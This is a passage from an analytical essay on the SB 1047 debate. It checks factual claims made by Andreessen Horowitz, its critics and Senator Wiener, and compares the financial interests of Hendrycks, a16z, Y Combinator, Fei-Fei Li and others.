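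The letter is also wrong about which companies the bill would reach. It notes that fine-tuning a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations would create a new covered model, then warns that this threshold had already been exceeded by at least three existing models, including Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4. But the threshold applied only to the computing power used for fine-tuning, and the letter compares it with the total used to train those models. In addition, none of the three models came from a little tech company.

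On other points, a16z had a case:

- It complained that the July text set no minimum cost for fine-tuned models. That was correct, and legislators added the $10 million floor later that month.
- It read the shutdown duty as covering every copy of an original model, even those outside the developer's control, because the text mentioned control only for modified versions. Wiener insisted that he had never intended this. The final text limited the duty to copies under the developer's control.
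- It accepted that perjury requires deliberate conduct, but worried about executives having to swear to uncertain predictions. The August amendments removed the perjury provisions.

Critics of a16z also made mistakes. *Lies and deception* faults the firm for warning of "civil and in some cases criminal liability" without explaining that such liability applied only to people who intentionally lied to the government. According to Wiener's letter, that limit applied only to criminal liability. Wiener also told the two firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe occurred. Three weeks later, Anthropic asked him to amend the bill because it let the state seek penalties before any harm occurred.

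These errors all favored the side that made them, as one would expect from people trying to win an argument, so they are poor evidence of a financial motive. *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047*, posted by the R Street Institute, also claims that developers would have to "guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, though the institute was not a venture investor. Wiener had no known financial interest in the bill either. A strong belief, like a large investment, may make people less willing to correct a mistake that helps their case.

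It takes more evidence to show that someone lied than that they were wrong. Lying is most plausible for the claim about proving that misuse was impossible, since a16z had read the definition and let the claim stand. But the letter's writers may not have reviewed an interview from six weeks earlier.

### Comparing the interests on both sides

The table sets Hendrycks's interest beside those of the three best-known opponents with investments in AI.

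| Person or firm | Financial interest | How the bill could have affected it | What the audience knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Shares in Gray Swan, value unpublished | More demand for safety testing | Nothing when he testified; public two weeks later |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in nearly 100 AI developers | Costs for the largest companies; fewer open models for the rest | That it was an investor, though not always which companies it owned |
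| Y Combinator | Shares in the startups it backs, about half of them in AI | Fewer open models | That it backed startups |
| Li | Co-founder of World Labs, valued at over $1 billion | Mostly indirect | Reported in the press, but not in her article |

The largest financial interest was almost certainly a16z's. But it was openly in the business of making money for its investors, so people didn't rely on it for impartial advice. It therefore had a strong bias but not much of a conflict of interest. Hendrycks and Li spoke as scientists, which gave people more reason to trust them and made it more important to know what they owned.

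Disclosing a financial interest helps people decide how carefully to check a claim, but it doesn't make the claim more accurate. Midha's firm was plainly an investor, and he was wrong about what developers would have to prove. Li was right that a better-funded university could one day train a model large enough for the bill to cover, though she did not disclose her company.

Money also influenced the supporters' side. Garry Tan of Y Combinator mocked a list of supporting organizations, some of them funded by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Legislators were entitled to know about that investment too, although Anthropic spent the summer trying to weaken the bill.

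Financial interests did not always determine which side people took. Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, supported SB 1047, as did some AI startups. *Lies and deception* reports that more than a hundred researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic also supported it. Staff at such companies often own shares in them, so many of these researchers supported a law that could have cost them money. Their support is therefore harder to dismiss as self-interest, but legislators still had to check whether they were right about the bill.
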